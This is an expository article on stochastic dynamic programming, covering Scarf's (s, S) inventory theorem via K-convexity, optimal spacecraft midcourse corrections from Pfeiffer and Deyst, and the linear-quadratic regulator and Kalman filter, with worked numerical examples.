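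With one period left, a storekeeper who starts with 1 unit has a 1/4 chance of having one left over and a 1/4 chance of being one short, so the expected cost is 0.25 + 1.25 = 1.5. The first row of the table gives this cost for each level of stock after any order has arrived. The lowest cost is 1, at a stock of 2. Ordering up to 2 costs 3 in total, including the charge. That is less than the cost of staying at 0, which is 5, but more than the cost of staying at 1, which is 1.5, so the storekeeper should order up to 2 from zero or below and otherwise order nothing.

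| Stock after any order | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One period left | 5 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Two periods left | 8 | 4.125 | 2.75 | 3.375 |
| Three periods left | 9.75 | 6.09 | 4.94 | 5.25 |

With one period left, the cost-to-go is 3 from a stock of zero or below, 1.5 from 1, 1 from 2 and 2 from 3. Each entry in the second row is the present period's cost plus the average of these values. For a stock of 2, this is 1 + (1 + 2 × 1.5 + 3)/4 = 2.75. Ordering up to 2 now costs 4.75 including the charge, which is less than the 8 for staying at 0 but more than the 4.125 for staying at 1. The rule is the same as before, and it doesn't change however many periods remain. In the notation of 1951, $s = 0$ and $S = 2$.

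A storekeeper who follows this rule indefinitely orders in 45% of periods and pays an average of 2.1 per period. One who restocks to 2 after every sale has lower holding and shortage costs, but orders in 75% of periods and pays an average of 2.5.

### Why one number is enough without a fixed charge

Let $G_n(y)$ be the expected cost with $n$ periods left when the stock after ordering is $y$, as in the rows of the table, and let $J_n(x)$ be the cost-to-go from stock $x$ before ordering. If $L(y)$ is the expected holding and shortage cost of one period and $D$ is the random demand, then

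$$G_n(y) = L(y) + E[J_{n-1}(y - D)],$$

$$J_n(x) = \min\Big\{ G_n(x),\; K + \min_{y > x} G_n(y) \Big\}.$$

Suppose first that $K = 0$ and that $G_n$ is convex, with its minimum at $S$. A storekeeper with less than $S$ in stock should order up to $S$, and one with more should order nothing, since any order would increase $G_n$. The cost-to-go is then constant up to $S$ and follows $G_n$ above it, so it is also convex, as the course notes *Inventory Management* show. Averaging over demand and adding the convex function $L$ both preserve convexity, so $G_{n+1}$ is convex too, and one target level is enough in every period.

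This argument fails when there is a fixed charge, because the cost-to-go may no longer be convex. In the example, the cost-to-go with one period left is 3 at stocks of −1 and 0, and 1.5 at a stock of 1. If it were convex, its value at 0 would be at most 2.25, the average of its values at −1 and 1.

The function $G_n$ can then have several dips. Suppose demand is exactly 1 unit every period, holding a unit for a period costs 1, a shortage costs 5 per unit and an order costs 4. With four periods left, having 1, 2, 3 or 4 units after ordering costs 7, 6, 7 or 6, respectively. A storekeeper with 4 units never has to order again, and one with 2 has to order once, halfway through. One with 3 pays to hold extra stock and still has to pay the order charge for the last unit.

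Such humps could break the two-number rule. If the hump at 3 were more than 4 high, it would be worth paying the charge to go from 3 units to 4 but not from 2 to 4, so the storekeeper would order with 3 units in stock but not with 2. A proof of the rule has to show that no hump can be that high.

### K-convexity

Gallego and Sethi (2004), in *K-Convexity in ℜn*, explain that researchers in the 1950s found the rule appealing but could not prove it, because the cost-to-go was neither convex nor concave. Herbert Scarf found the proof, which he presented at a Stanford symposium in 1959, according to INFORMS's *Brief Biography*, and published in 1960.

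Scarf's solution was a weaker property than convexity that survives the backward step. In a form equivalent to the one Feinberg uses in *Optimality Conditions for Inventory Control* (2016), a function $f$ is *K-convex* if, for any three points $x < z < y$,

$$f(z) \le f(x) + \frac{z-x}{y-x}\,\big[K + f(y) - f(x)\big].$$

If $K = 0$, this is ordinary convexity, which means that the graph never rises above a straight line joining two of its points. If $K$ is positive, the right-hand end of the line is first raised by $K$. In Gallego and Sethi's description, an observer at height $K$ above the graph at $y$ can see every point of the graph to the left. In the example with four periods left, an observer 4 above the graph at a stock of 4 is at height 10. The line of sight to the point at 2, which has height 6, passes 3 at height 8. The hump there reaches only 7, so it doesn't block the view.

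If $G_n$ is K-convex, continuous and high at both ends, the best policy has the (s, S) form. Let $S$ be its lowest point, and let $s$ be the smallest stock at which $G_n(s) \le K + G_n(S)$. There are three ranges to check:

- Below $s$, staying put costs more than $K + G_n(S)$, so the storekeeper should order up to $S$.
- Between $s$ and $S$, the graph lies below the line from the point at $s$ to the raised point at $S$. Neither end of this line is higher than $K + G_n(S)$, so ordering brings no gain.
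- Above $S$, consider an order that would raise the stock from $x$ to $y$. The graph at $x$ lies below the line from the point at $S$ to the raised point at $y$, and neither end is higher than $K + G_n(y)$. The order would therefore cost at least as much as it saves.

It remains to show that $G_{n+1}$ is K-convex. Under the (s, S) policy, $J_n$ is flat at height $K + G_n(S)$ up to $s$ and equals $G_n$ beyond it. The condition holds for any two points on the flat part, and for any two points to the right of $s$ because $G_n$ is K-convex. That leaves a point $x$ on the flat part and a point $y$ to the right of $s$. The line from $x$ to the raised point at $y$ starts at height $K + G_n(S)$ and cannot slope downwards, since $G_n(y) \ge G_n(S)$, so it never falls below the flat part. Beyond $s$, it is at least as high as the line from $s$ to the same raised point, because both start at the same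 height and the line from $x$ starts climbing earlier. The graph lies below the line from $s$, so it also lies below the line from $x$.

This makes $J_n$ K-convex. Averaging K-convex functions and adding the convex function $L$ both preserve K-convexity, so $G_{n+1}$ is K-convex too. The induction starts from $G_1 = L$, which is convex. $s$ and $S$ may differ between periods, though they don't in the first example.

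Knowing the form of the policy makes the best one much easier to compute. Zheng and Federgruen's *Finding optimal (s, S) policies* (1991) gives an algorithm that finds the best pair for an unlimited horizon with only about 2.4 times the computation needed to evaluate a single pair.

### What the proof assumes

The proof still holds when units have a price, as long as the price per unit is constant. If each unit costs $c$, raising the stock from $x$ to $y$ costs $cy - cx$ on top of the fixed charge. The first term can be added to $G_n(y)$ without affecting K-convexity, because it is a straight line, and the second doesn't depend on the order. Quantity discounts break the argument because the cost no longer splits in this way. Evan Porteus showed in *On the Optimality of Generalized (s, S) Policies* that, for certain demand distributions, the best rule is then a generalised one, which can have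 several reorder levels, each with its own target.

The expected holding and shortage cost must also be convex. Edward Zabel showed in *A Note on the Optimality of (S, s) Policies in Inventory Theory* that, given the linear order cost, Scarf's proof requires no other property of this cost function, not even smoothness. A shortage cost proportional to the number of missing units satisfies the condition, but the flat penalty in the 1951 paper may not. Scarf's theorem therefore does not necessarily justify the rule in that paper's model, where Arrow and colleagues had assumed it.

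The rule can fail when the shortage penalty is flat. Suppose demand is 1 or 3 with equal probability, a leftover unit costs 4, any shortage costs 20 regardless of size, and an order costs 7. With one period left, the expected costs of starting with 0, 1, 2 or 3 units without ordering are 20, 10, 12 and 4, and ordering up to 3 costs 11 in total. The storekeeper should order with 0 or 2 units in stock, but not with 1. Having 2 units is worse than having 1 because the second unit is left over if demand is 1 and doesn't prevent the penalty if demand is 3. *The Optimality of (s, S) Policies for a Stochastic Inventory Problem* contains a proof that the rule remains optimal with a flat penalty if larger demands are never more likely than smaller ones.

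Shortages must also be expensive enough to make ordering worthwhile. Suppose a unit costs 10 to buy and a waiting customer costs 2 per period. If the storekeeper discounts each future period by a factor of 0.7, making the customer wait forever costs 2/(1 − 0.7) = 6.67, which is less than buying the unit. The best policy is then never to order, so there is no reorder level. Feinberg gives the general threshold for the discount factor, which is 0.8 here.

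Scarf proved the result for a finite horizon, and Donald Iglehart extended it to an infinite one in *Optimality of (s, S) Policies in the Infinite Horizon Dynamic Inventory Problem*. Extending the result to several products that share an order charge has proved harder. Gallego and Sethi report that one attempted proof depends on the target levels rising over time, a condition that nobody can check in advance.

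### When customers don't wait

Iglehart's paper also covers deliveries that take time. If customers wait for items that are out of stock, a delivery delay hardly complicates the problem. Suppose an order takes two periods to arrive. By then all earlier orders will have arrived too, and all demand in the meantime will have been subtracted from the stock, even if the shelf was empty. The storekeeper therefore needs to know only the stock on hand plus outstanding orders, minus what waiting customers are owed. An (s, S) policy applied to this total is optimal.

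Lost sales also make no difference when deliveries are immediate, at least in the small example. Whether unmet demand waits or disappears, the storekeeper next orders up to 2 for the same charge of 2, so the table stays the same.

The problem is much harder when deliveries are slow and sales are lost because customers won't wait for stock. For example, a store might have an empty shelf, 2 units on order, and demand for exactly 1 unit on each of the next two days. If both units arrive in time for the first day, the storekeeper sells both and has none left. If they arrive on the second day, the first customer leaves without buying and one unit is left over. If the first customer had waited, no stock would be left in either case. With lost sales, the state therefore has to include the size of each outstanding order separately, not just the total on order.

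The number of states then grows exponentially with the delay, an instance of what Bellman called the *curse of dimensionality*. If each order can be anything from 0 to 9 units, four outstanding orders have 10,000 possible combinations for every level of stock. *Asymptotic Optimality of Constant-Order Policies for Lost Sales Inventory Models* (Goldberg, Katz-Rogozhnikov and colleagues, 2012) cites a calculation by Paul Zipkin that required 228,581 states for a delay of four periods. The simple rule of ordering up to a target level is also not optimal, even with no fixed charge and a delay of just one period, and nobody knows a simple description of the optimal policy.

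Some very simple rules nevertheless come close to the optimum. One is to order the same quantity every period, slightly less than average demand, regardless of the stock on hand. In Zipkin's calculations with a delay of four periods, this never cost more than twice the optimum, and in 38% of cases it cost at most 12% more. Goldberg and colleagues prove that the best constant order approaches the optimum as the delay grows. With a long delay, so much random demand occurs between placing an order and receiving it that today's stock is a poor guide to what the storekeeper will need when the order arrives. A policy that responds to stock therefore loses its usual advantage over a fixed plan such as a constant order.

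Their bounds guarantee this only for impractically long delays. Linwei Xin and Goldberg later proved in *Optimality gap of constant-order policies decays exponentially in the lead time* (2014) that the excess cost shrinks exponentially as the delay increases. Target levels, by contrast, do well when losing a sale costs far more than holding a unit. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (2025) includes a survey of newer rules that combine the two ideas, such as ordering up to a target but never more than a fixed amount at once. For networks of warehouses, researchers have also used ordering rules learned from data.

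## Correcting a spacecraft's course in the 1960s

Engineers first applied dynamic programming to flight paths in problems where chance plays no part. In *An application of dynamic programming to the determination of optimal satellite trajectories*, Bellman and Dreyfus (1959) calculated a satellite's trajectory, treating the Earth as flat for simplicity. They also found how an aircraft should climb to reach a given height in the shortest time. In *The optimization of multi-stage orbit transfer processes by dynamic programming*, Smith (1961), at RAND, showed how to plan a change of orbit in several stages. In *An Optimal Orbital Control Process for a 24-hour Communication Satellite*, Burkhart and Smith (1962) calculated how a satellite's useful life depends on the fuel it uses to adjust its orbit, and discussed how errors in measuring the orbit would affect the result.

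A spacecraft on its way to another planet poses a harder problem, because nobody knows exactly where it is heading. Small errors at launch grow into a large miss at the planet. Tracking gradually reveals the miss, and the spacecraft can fire a small rocket motor to correct it, but carries little propellant. In *A Dynamic Programming Analysis of Multiple Guidance Corrections of a Trajectory* (1964), Carl Pfeiffer of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California asked when the spacecraft should fire its motor and how much of the predicted miss it should correct. He aimed to minimise the expected square of the final miss without exceeding a fixed supply of propellant.

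An early correction needs less propellant because a small change of direction has longer to take effect, but a late one can use more tracking data. Pfeiffer studied this trade-off in a simplified model. The spacecraft flies in a straight line at a known speed towards a planet without gravity, and can miss it in only one direction. If $\tau$ seconds remain until closest approach, shifting the arrival point by a distance $m$ takes a sideways velocity change of $m/\tau$.

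The motor is also imperfect. In Pfeiffer's numerical example, each firing has a typical error of 1% of its size, plus 0.1 m/s regardless of size. For a predicted miss of 1,000 km, this gives:

| Time to closest approach | Velocity change needed | Miss caused by the 1% error | Miss caused by the 0.1 m/s error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 s (11.6 days) | 1 m/s | 10 km | 100 km |
| 500,000 s (5.8 days) | 2 m/s | 10 km | 50 km |
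| 100,000 s (28 hours) | 10 m/s | 10 km | 10 km |
| 55,000 s (15 hours) | 18.2 m/s | 10 km | 5.5 km |

Motor errors are therefore another reason to wait, because a late error has less time to carry the spacecraft off course.

### Deciding from an estimate

The storekeeper in the previous section could count the stock before ordering. Flight controllers can't see the true miss, so it can't serve as the state. What they can use is everything they know about it, which is a *belief state*: the probability distribution of the true state given all the observations so far. When errors are normally distributed, two numbers describe this distribution completely. Pfeiffer's state therefore has three parts:

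- $m$ is the estimated miss.
- $w$ is the variance of the error in that estimate.
- $v$ is the propellant left, measured by the total velocity change it can produce.

Tracking changes the first two. Suppose new data alone would give an estimate with error variance $r$. The combined estimate is an average of the old and new ones, weighted by $1/w$ and $1/r$, and its variance $w'$ satisfies

$$\frac{1}{w'} = \frac{1}{w} + \frac{1}{r}.$$

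If the old estimate is 1,000 km and the new data give 800 km, each with a standard error of 200 km, the combined estimate is 900 km with a standard error of 141 km. This is a simple case of the Kalman filter, which the next section covers.

Firing changes all three parts. If the spacecraft corrects a fraction $d$ of the estimated miss, and the motor's proportional and fixed errors have standard deviations $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_b$, then

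$$m \to (1-d)\,m, \qquad w \to w + (\sigma_a d m)^2 + (\sigma_b \tau)^2, \qquad v \to v - \frac{d\,|m|}{\tau}.$$

A correction thus reduces the estimated miss but makes it less certain.

Before new tracking data arrive, the expected value of the next estimate equals the present one. If controllers expected it to be higher, they should already have raised the present estimate. The estimate will still move, and the variance of that movement is $w - w'$, the amount by which tracking reduces the variance of the error. If tracking cuts the standard error from 200 km to 100 km, the estimate typically moves by $\sqrt{200^2 - 100^2}$, or 173 km. Waiting is valuable because controllers can take this movement into account before using propellant.

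### The recursion and its shortcuts

Let $J_i(m,w,v)$ be the lowest expected squared final miss from decision time $i$. The spacecraft pays no immediate cost for firing, but it has less propellant afterwards. The Bellman equation is

$$J_i(m,w,v) = \min_{0 \le d \le 1} E\big[\,J_{i+1}(m',w',v')\,\big],$$

where $m'$, $w'$ and $v'$ are the three parts of the state after the correction and the next round of tracking. At the final opportunity, with $\tau_f$ seconds to go, the spacecraft can correct at most $v\tau_f$. The squared miss is then, on average, the variance after firing plus the square of any estimated miss that the propellant couldn't correct. Pfeiffer shows that minimising this also comes close to maximising the chance of arriving within a given distance of the target, as long as the uncorrected part is small.

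In principle the solution is a set of tables, one for each decision time, calculated backwards from the last. With 100 values for each part of the state, each table would have a million entries, and Pfeiffer's example has about 190 decision times. According to the report, this "could present a difficult computational problem".

Pfeiffer's own version of the recursion takes a shortcut by using the cost-to-go of the average next state in place of the average cost-to-go over the possible next states. The two can differ a great deal. Suppose the estimated miss is zero now, and tracking will shift the estimate 100 km to one side or the other with equal probability. The average next estimate is zero, which needs no correction, but the spacecraft is certain to face an estimated miss of 100 km.

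Pfeiffer avoided the tables by imposing two restrictions. The spacecraft had to either correct the whole estimated miss or not fire, and he based each decision on the assumption that there would be at most one correction before the final one. Both restrictions came from existing practice. Every firing disturbs the spacecraft's normal cruise and risks a failure of the command or propulsion system, so engineers wanted as few firings as possible. Pfeiffer also argued that correcting the whole miss is close to optimal when the correction comes much earlier than the final one, since removing any remainder later would take far more propellant.

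Under these restrictions a formula replaces the tables. If the estimate at the final opportunity will have a standard deviation of $q$, and the remaining propellant can correct $\lambda$ standard deviations, then the expected square of the uncorrected part is $q^2 g(\lambda)$, where

$$g(\lambda) = 2\int_\lambda^\infty (z-\lambda)^2 f(z)\,dz$$

and $f$ is the standard normal density. With no propellant left, $g$ is 1. Enough propellant for one standard deviation reduces it to 0.15, and enough for two reduces it to about 0.01. A modest reserve therefore removes most of the risk. The expected squared final miss is this term plus the remaining tracking uncertainty and the errors of the last firing.

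### When to fire

At each decision time, Pfeiffer's rule works as follows:

1. Calculate the expected squared final miss if the spacecraft corrects now and at the final opportunity.
2. Calculate it for a correction at the final opportunity only. If this is at least as good, don't fire.
3. Otherwise, calculate it for a correction at the next decision time and at the final opportunity.
4. Subtract the result of step 3 from that of step 1. If this difference, the *switching function*, is positive, wait. If it is zero or negative, fire.

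At the next decision time, the controllers repeat the calculation with a new estimate. The spacecraft may therefore fire its engine more than twice in all, although the controllers assume at each decision that it won't.

Suppose that 500,000 seconds remain, and the estimated miss is 1,000 km with a standard error of 200 km. To keep the arithmetic short, assume the spacecraft can fire only now, with 250,000 seconds to go, or with 55,000 seconds to go. If it doesn't fire, tracking will reduce the standard error to 100 km by the second opportunity and to 20 km by the third. The motor errors are those in the table.

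With 8 m/s of propellant, the spacecraft should wait. Firing now uses 2 m/s and leaves 6 m/s, enough to correct an error of 330 km at the end, or 1.6 standard deviations of the final estimate. Waiting uses about 4 m/s and leaves enough to correct only 220 km, but this covers 2.2 standard deviations because a correction based on better data leaves less error. The typical final miss (the square root of the expected square) is about 44 km if the spacecraft fires now and 24 km if it waits.

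With 4 m/s, the spacecraft should fire now. That leaves 2 m/s in reserve, whereas a spacecraft that waits will have nothing left if the estimate stays at 1,000 km, and too little if it grows. The typical final miss is about 130 km if the spacecraft fires now and 155 km if it waits. Pfeiffer's rule leads to the wrong choice because it treats the estimate as certain to stay at 1,000 km, which puts the final miss after waiting at only 104 km.

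A separate rule applies when the spacecraft has too little propellant to correct the whole miss, or when engineers have limited the number of firings. It then corrects as much as it can, at a time chosen with a simpler switching function. Pfeiffer treats this rule as intuitively obvious and doesn't prove it. The extension to misses in two or three dimensions is also informal, and reduces them to an equivalent one-dimensional problem.

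### A calculated approach to Mars

Pfeiffer tested the rule on figures meant to resemble an approach to Mars. The spacecraft starts a million seconds from impact, travels at 5 km/s and can change its velocity by 20 m/s in total. At the start, the standard error of the predicted miss is about 1,000 km. The spacecraft takes a star sighting every 5,000 seconds and may correct its course after each one. The last opportunity comes about 15 hours before impact, when an entry capsule might separate from the main craft.

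Only a Monte Carlo test, which simulates many flights with random errors, could measure the rule's average performance. Pfeiffer instead constructed four cases. In each, the estimated miss is a fixed multiple of its standard deviation: 0.1, 1, 2 or 3. The estimate starts at zero, grows as data come in, and returns to zero after a correction before growing again. Susan Finley wrote the program, which ran on an IBM 1620 computer.

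Only the three-sigma case required more than two corrections. This suggests that the assumption of two corrections is usually consistent with the corrections the rule then makes. Pfeiffer never computed the best policy, so the results do not show how close the rule comes to it. The constructed cases are also more predictable than a real flight, in which the estimate can move either way.

### Corrections with perfect knowledge

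Stern and Potter (1965), in *Optimization of Midcourse Velocity Corrections*, instead assumed that tracking had already made the uncertainty negligible, and looked for the schedule of corrections that removes a known miss with the smallest total velocity change. They proved that the best schedule never needs more corrections than there are conditions to satisfy at arrival. A spacecraft that must reach a given point at a given time has three conditions, one for each coordinate. If the arrival time may vary slightly, only two remain, because a miss along the direction of approach just makes the spacecraft early or late.

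The proof shows how to eliminate surplus corrections. Suppose a schedule uses three corrections to remove a miss with two components. The effects of the three corrections at the target are three arrows in a plane, so some combination of them adds up to zero. Adding or subtracting a multiple of this combination changes the sizes of the corrections without changing their joint effect. At least one of these two options doesn't increase the total velocity change, and a large enough multiple reduces one of the corrections to zero. The remaining two corrections remove the same miss with no more fuel.

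For Pfeiffer's one-dimensional problem, this theorem implies that a single correction is best, and the spacecraft should make it immediately, when it takes the least fuel. Uncertainty is therefore the only reason to delay or divide a correction in that problem. On a real, curved path, a second correction can save fuel even with perfect knowledge, because the best time to correct a miss in one direction may be a poor time to correct one in another.

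### Correcting only part of the miss

Deyst (1967), in *Optimal Control in the Presence of Measurement Uncertainties*, a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), kept the uncertainty and solved the recursion without Pfeiffer's restrictions. Deyst minimised the expected fuel for a flight to Mars with corrections at fixed times. The last correction was compulsory and removed all of the remaining estimated miss.

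Deyst made the problem manageable by leaving out motor errors. The schedule of measurements is fixed, so the variance of the estimate at every stage can be worked out before launch. It no longer needs a place in the state, and neither does the propellant, which is now the cost and has no limit. When the arrival time may vary and the spacecraft stays in the plane of its planned path, the estimated miss $m$ is the only state variable. The Bellman equation is

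$$C_n(m) = \min_u \Big\{\, |u| + E\big[\,C_{n+1}(m + \theta_n u + s)\,\big] \Big\}.$$

Here $C_n(m)$ is the lowest expected fuel from correction $n$ onwards, $u$ is the velocity change, $\theta_n$ is how far one unit of velocity change shifts the arrival point, and $s$ is the random change in the estimate before the next correction. Unlike Pfeiffer's recursion, this one averages over all possible values of the next estimate.

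The best policy has a threshold at each correction time. The spacecraft does nothing if the estimated miss is below the threshold, and corrects only the excess if it is above. Each extra unit of velocity change saves some fuel later, but the saving shrinks as the estimated miss approaches zero, because tracking may soon show that the true miss is smaller or on the other side of the target. At the threshold, the expected saving from an extra unit equals the fuel it uses.

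The rule resembles that of a storekeeper who pays no fixed charge per order and buys just enough to reach the target stock level. Pfeiffer's colleagues saw a risk in every firing. That risk, which Deyst's cost function leaves out, would act like a fixed charge and favour fewer, larger corrections.

The numerical example is a flight of 6,160 hours with corrections 1, 2 and 56 hours after launch into the interplanetary path. After one hour the predicted miss has a standard error of about 119,000 miles. The second hourly measurement cuts this to about 7,500 miles, because the two together give the spacecraft's speed. The thresholds are 158,100 miles at one hour and 6,800 miles at two. If the estimated miss at one hour is 200,000 miles, the spacecraft should therefore correct only the 41,900 miles above the threshold, using 2.2 miles per hour of velocity change. Correcting the rest an hour later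 takes 23% more fuel, but by then the controllers have a far better estimate of the miss.

| Rule | Expected velocity change |
|---|---|
| One total correction at 56 hours | 22.1 mph |
| Total corrections at 1, 2 and 56 hours | 16.7 mph |
| Fixed fractions: 31% at 1 hour, 97% at 2 hours, the rest at 56 hours | about 13.9 mph |
| Best policy | 13.4 mph (6 m/s) |

Acting earlier accounts for most of the fuel saving over a single correction, and correcting only part of the miss at one hour accounts for most of the rest. Breakwell and Striebel's rule with fixed fractions uses only 4% more fuel than the best policy. In this example, the exact calculation was more useful for evaluating the simple rule than for replacing it.

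Deyst checked the result with 3,000 simulated flights, whose corrections totaled 13.2 mph on average. About 61% of the flights needed less than the average, and fewer than 1% needed more than three times as much. The thesis also replaces the compulsory last correction with a penalty on the squared final miss. With a heavy penalty, the thresholds at one and two hours stay the same, and the last correction leaves 500 miles of the estimated miss uncorrected.

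These figures are also relevant to Pfeiffer's requirement to correct all of the error or none of it, since total corrections at the three times used 25% more fuel than the best policy. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Pfeiffer's rule, because a spacecraft following it might have skipped the correction at one hour.

When the arrival time is fixed, two components of the miss matter, and a region in the plane replaces the threshold. The spacecraft does nothing if its estimated arrival point is inside the region. If the point is outside, the motor moves it to the boundary. Deyst found another threshold rule for the Apollo capsule's return through the atmosphere. The capsule steers by rolling to point its lift left or right, and it should roll to the other side only when the predicted miss passes a set value.

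Deyst judged that most problems with more than three state variables were "virtually impossible with contemporary computers". Stern (1967), reviewing the same laboratory's work in *Review of NASA Sponsored Research at the Experimental Astronomy Laboratory*, considered the method practical for one or two control variables. Pfeiffer (1970), in *On optimal stochastic orbital transfer strategy*, returned to the full recursion and saved storage by representing the cost-to-go only near its local minima. Restricting the motion also makes the problem easier. Ciancarelli, Ferretti and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Programming Techniques for Planar Orbital Transfer of Low Earth Orbit Satellites*, solve the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation for satellites that change orbit within a single plane, and obtain a policy that gives the thrust for each state.

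### What spacecraft actually did

Mariner 2, which flew past Venus in 1962, followed a much simpler procedure. According to Pfeiffer, engineers studied the expected tracking and motor errors before launch and chose a suitable time for a single correction. They decided how much propellant to carry by calculating how large a correction the likely launch errors would require at that time. During the flight, they used tracking to determine the size of the correction but not its timing. In 1967 Deyst still described a single total correction as the usual technique.

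Engineers could improve such a schedule without dynamic programming. The MIT Instrumentation Laboratory memo *Optimization of Midcourse Correction Times* (Fitzgerald, 1963) discusses shifting each planned correction slightly and calculating the effect on a combined measure of final error and velocity change. This improves a fixed timetable, whereas with Pfeiffer's rule the time is chosen during the flight, from the latest estimate.

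Flight practice clearly influenced the theory, since Pfeiffer took both restrictions from the guidance of spacecraft that were already flying. There is less evidence that the theory influenced flight practice. Pfeiffer thought the rule was simple enough to use during a mission, but the next step planned in 1964 was more simulation, and Deyst tested the thresholds only on a computer.

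## Steering a noisy linear system: a problem solved exactly

Deyst's warning about problems with more than three state variables doesn't apply to one important class of problems, in which the next state is a linear function of the present state and action plus random disturbances, and costs are quadratic. For these problems, the backward calculation needs no tables, even with dozens of variables. Engineers call this the *linear-quadratic regulator* problem. A regulator keeps a quantity, such as a ship's heading, near a desired value, and the state measures the deviation from that value.

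The engineer Rudolf Kalman published the best-known solution in 1960. In *Kalman on dynamics and control*, Bernhard and Deschamps (2017) report that Kalman traced the problem to work by Wiener and Hall in about 1943, and that Merriam published the right equation for a problem with a single control in 1959. Kalman's 1958 work on the problem with Koepcke explicitly used Bellman's dynamic programming.

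### One number per stage

Let the state be a single number $x$ that changes according to

$$x_{k+1} = a x_k + b u_k + w_k,$$

where $u_k$ is the action and $w_k$ is a random disturbance with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, independent of everything before it. Each stage costs $q x_k^2 + r u_k^2$, with $r$ positive, and the final state costs $p_N x_N^2$.

Suppose the cost-to-go at stage $k+1$ has the form $p_{k+1}x^2 + c_{k+1}$, as it does at the end, where $c_N = 0$. The Bellman equation is then

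$$J_k(x) = \min_u \Big\{ q x^2 + r u^2 + p_{k+1}\, E\big[(ax + bu + w_k)^2\big] + c_{k+1} \Big\}.$$

The expected square equals $(ax+bu)^2 + \sigma^2$, because the disturbance averages zero and the cross term vanishes. Setting the derivative with respect to $u$ to zero gives the best action,

$$u = -\frac{a b\, p_{k+1}}{r + b^2 p_{k+1}}\, x,$$

and substituting it back gives $J_k(x) = p_k x^2 + c_k$, with

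$$p_k = q + \frac{a^2 r\, p_{k+1}}{r + b^2 p_{k+1}}, \qquad c_k = c_{k+1} + \sigma^2 p_{k+1}.$$

The cost-to-go is quadratic again, and by induction it is quadratic at every stage. A single weight $p_k$, plus a constant that does not affect the action, replaces the table of costs-to-go.

In the simplest example, $a$, $b$, $q$, $r$ and the final weight all equal 1, so the state moves to $x + u + w$ and each stage costs $x^2 + u^2$. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, the calculation runs as follows:

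| Stages left | Weight on $x^2$ | Best action | Cost added by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | −0.5x | 1 |
| 2 | 1.6 | −0.6x | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1.615 | −0.615x | 4.1 |
| 4 | 1.618 | −0.618x | 5.7 |

The weights approach the solution of $p = 1 + p/(1+p)$, which is the golden ratio, 1.618. When many stages remain, the best action therefore removes 61.8% of the deviation at each stage, and the average cost is 1.618 per stage. Removing the whole deviation every time would raise the average cost to 2 per stage, and doing nothing would let the deviation wander further and further from zero.

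The variance $\sigma^2$ appears only in the constant. With quadratic costs, noise adds the same amount to the expected cost wherever the action sends the state, so the best action is the same as it would be without noise. This property is called *certainty equivalence*, and it lets the decision maker find the best action by replacing every random quantity with its expected value. Herbert Simon in 1956 and Henri Theil in 1957 found it in economics, for particular cases in which the state is known. It fails for the storekeeper, who holds extra stock because demand is random and a missing unit costs more than a leftover one.

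The disturbance also has to be independent of the action. Suppose the effect of an action, $b$, varies randomly from stage to stage with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. The cost-to-go is still quadratic, but larger actions now create more noise, so the best long-run action shrinks from $-0.618x$ to $-0.554x$. The proportional motor error in Pfeiffer's spacecraft problem is noise of this kind.

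### Many variables at once

With several variables, the same calculation uses matrices. The dynamics are $x_{k+1} = A x_k + B u_k + w_k$, and the backward step is

$$P_k = Q + A^T P_{k+1} A - A^T P_{k+1} B\,(R + B^T P_{k+1} B)^{-1} B^T P_{k+1} A,$$

$$u_k = -L_k x_k, \qquad L_k = (R + B^T P_{k+1} B)^{-1} B^T P_{k+1} A.$$

The first line is the *Riccati recursion*. The symbols are as follows:

- $x_k$ is the state, a column of $n$ numbers, and $u_k$ is the action, a column of $m$ numbers.
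- $A$ (size $n \times n$) and $B$ ($n \times m$) give the effects of the present state and action on the next state.
- $w_k$ is the disturbance, with mean zero and covariance matrix $W$.
- $Q$ and $R$ are symmetric matrices of cost weights, so that a stage costs $x_k^T Q x_k + u_k^T R u_k$. The action cost is positive for every nonzero action, and the state cost is never negative.
- $P_k$ is the matrix of weights in the cost-to-go, which is $x^T P_k x$ plus a constant. The recursion starts from the terminal weights $P_N$.
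- $L_k$ is the *gain*, the matrix that turns the state into the action.
- $T$ marks a transpose, and $-1$ an inverse.

The constant grows at each backward step by the trace of $P_{k+1}W$ (the sum of its diagonal entries), which is the only term where the covariance $W$ appears.

A spacecraft's position and velocity take six numbers, so a table with 100 values for each would need to store a trillion entries per stage. The symmetric matrix $P_k$ that replaces it has only 21 different entries. The gains don't depend on what happens along the way, so a computer can calculate them all in advance.

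Kalman considered the main contribution of his 1960 control paper to be the conditions under which the problem has a sensible long-run solution. One is *controllability*, which means that from any state, some sequence of actions leads to zero. If $b = 0$ in the one-variable example, no action has an effect, and the weight grows by 1 at every step instead of settling. The other is *observability*, which here means that every nonzero state eventually incurs a cost. If a state doubles at every stage but incurs no cost, the lowest-cost policy is to do nothing while it grows without limit. Kalman proved that when both conditions hold, the weights converge and the resulting policy brings an undisturbed system back towards zero.

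### When the state is hidden

So far the decision maker has known the state exactly. Now suppose that each stage brings only a measurement $y = x + v$, where $v$ is a normally distributed error with variance $\rho$. If the disturbances and the initial uncertainty are also normal, the belief state consists of an estimate $\hat{x}$ and the variance $\Sigma$ of its error. The *Kalman filter* updates both in two steps. For the example $x_{k+1} = x_k + u_k + w_k$, they are:

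1. **Predict.** After an action $u$, the predicted state is $\bar{x} = \hat{x} + u$. The disturbance adds to the uncertainty, so the variance becomes $\bar\Sigma = \Sigma + \sigma^2$.
2. **Correct.** When the next measurement $y$ arrives, the new estimate is $\bar{x} + g(y - \bar{x})$, where $g = \bar\Sigma/(\bar\Sigma + \rho)$. The variance falls to $(1-g)\bar\Sigma$.

The correction step uses the same weighted average that combined old and new tracking data in Pfeiffer's problem, and the filter gain $g$ is the weight on the new measurement. The filter doesn't need to store old measurements.

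The filter's variance also obeys a Riccati recursion, but one that runs forwards from the first measurement instead of backwards from the last decision. If $\sigma^2$ and $\rho$ are both 1 and the variance before the first measurement is 1, the variances before later measurements are 1.5, 1.6, 1.615 and so on, the same numbers as the cost weights. Kalman called this correspondence *duality*. With these values, $g$ approaches 0.618.

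Suppose the estimate is 10. The regulator's action is −6.18, so the filter predicts 3.82. If the next measurement is 5, the filter moves the estimate 61.8% of the way from 3.82 to 5, which gives 4.55. The next action is then −2.81.

### Why the same gain is still best

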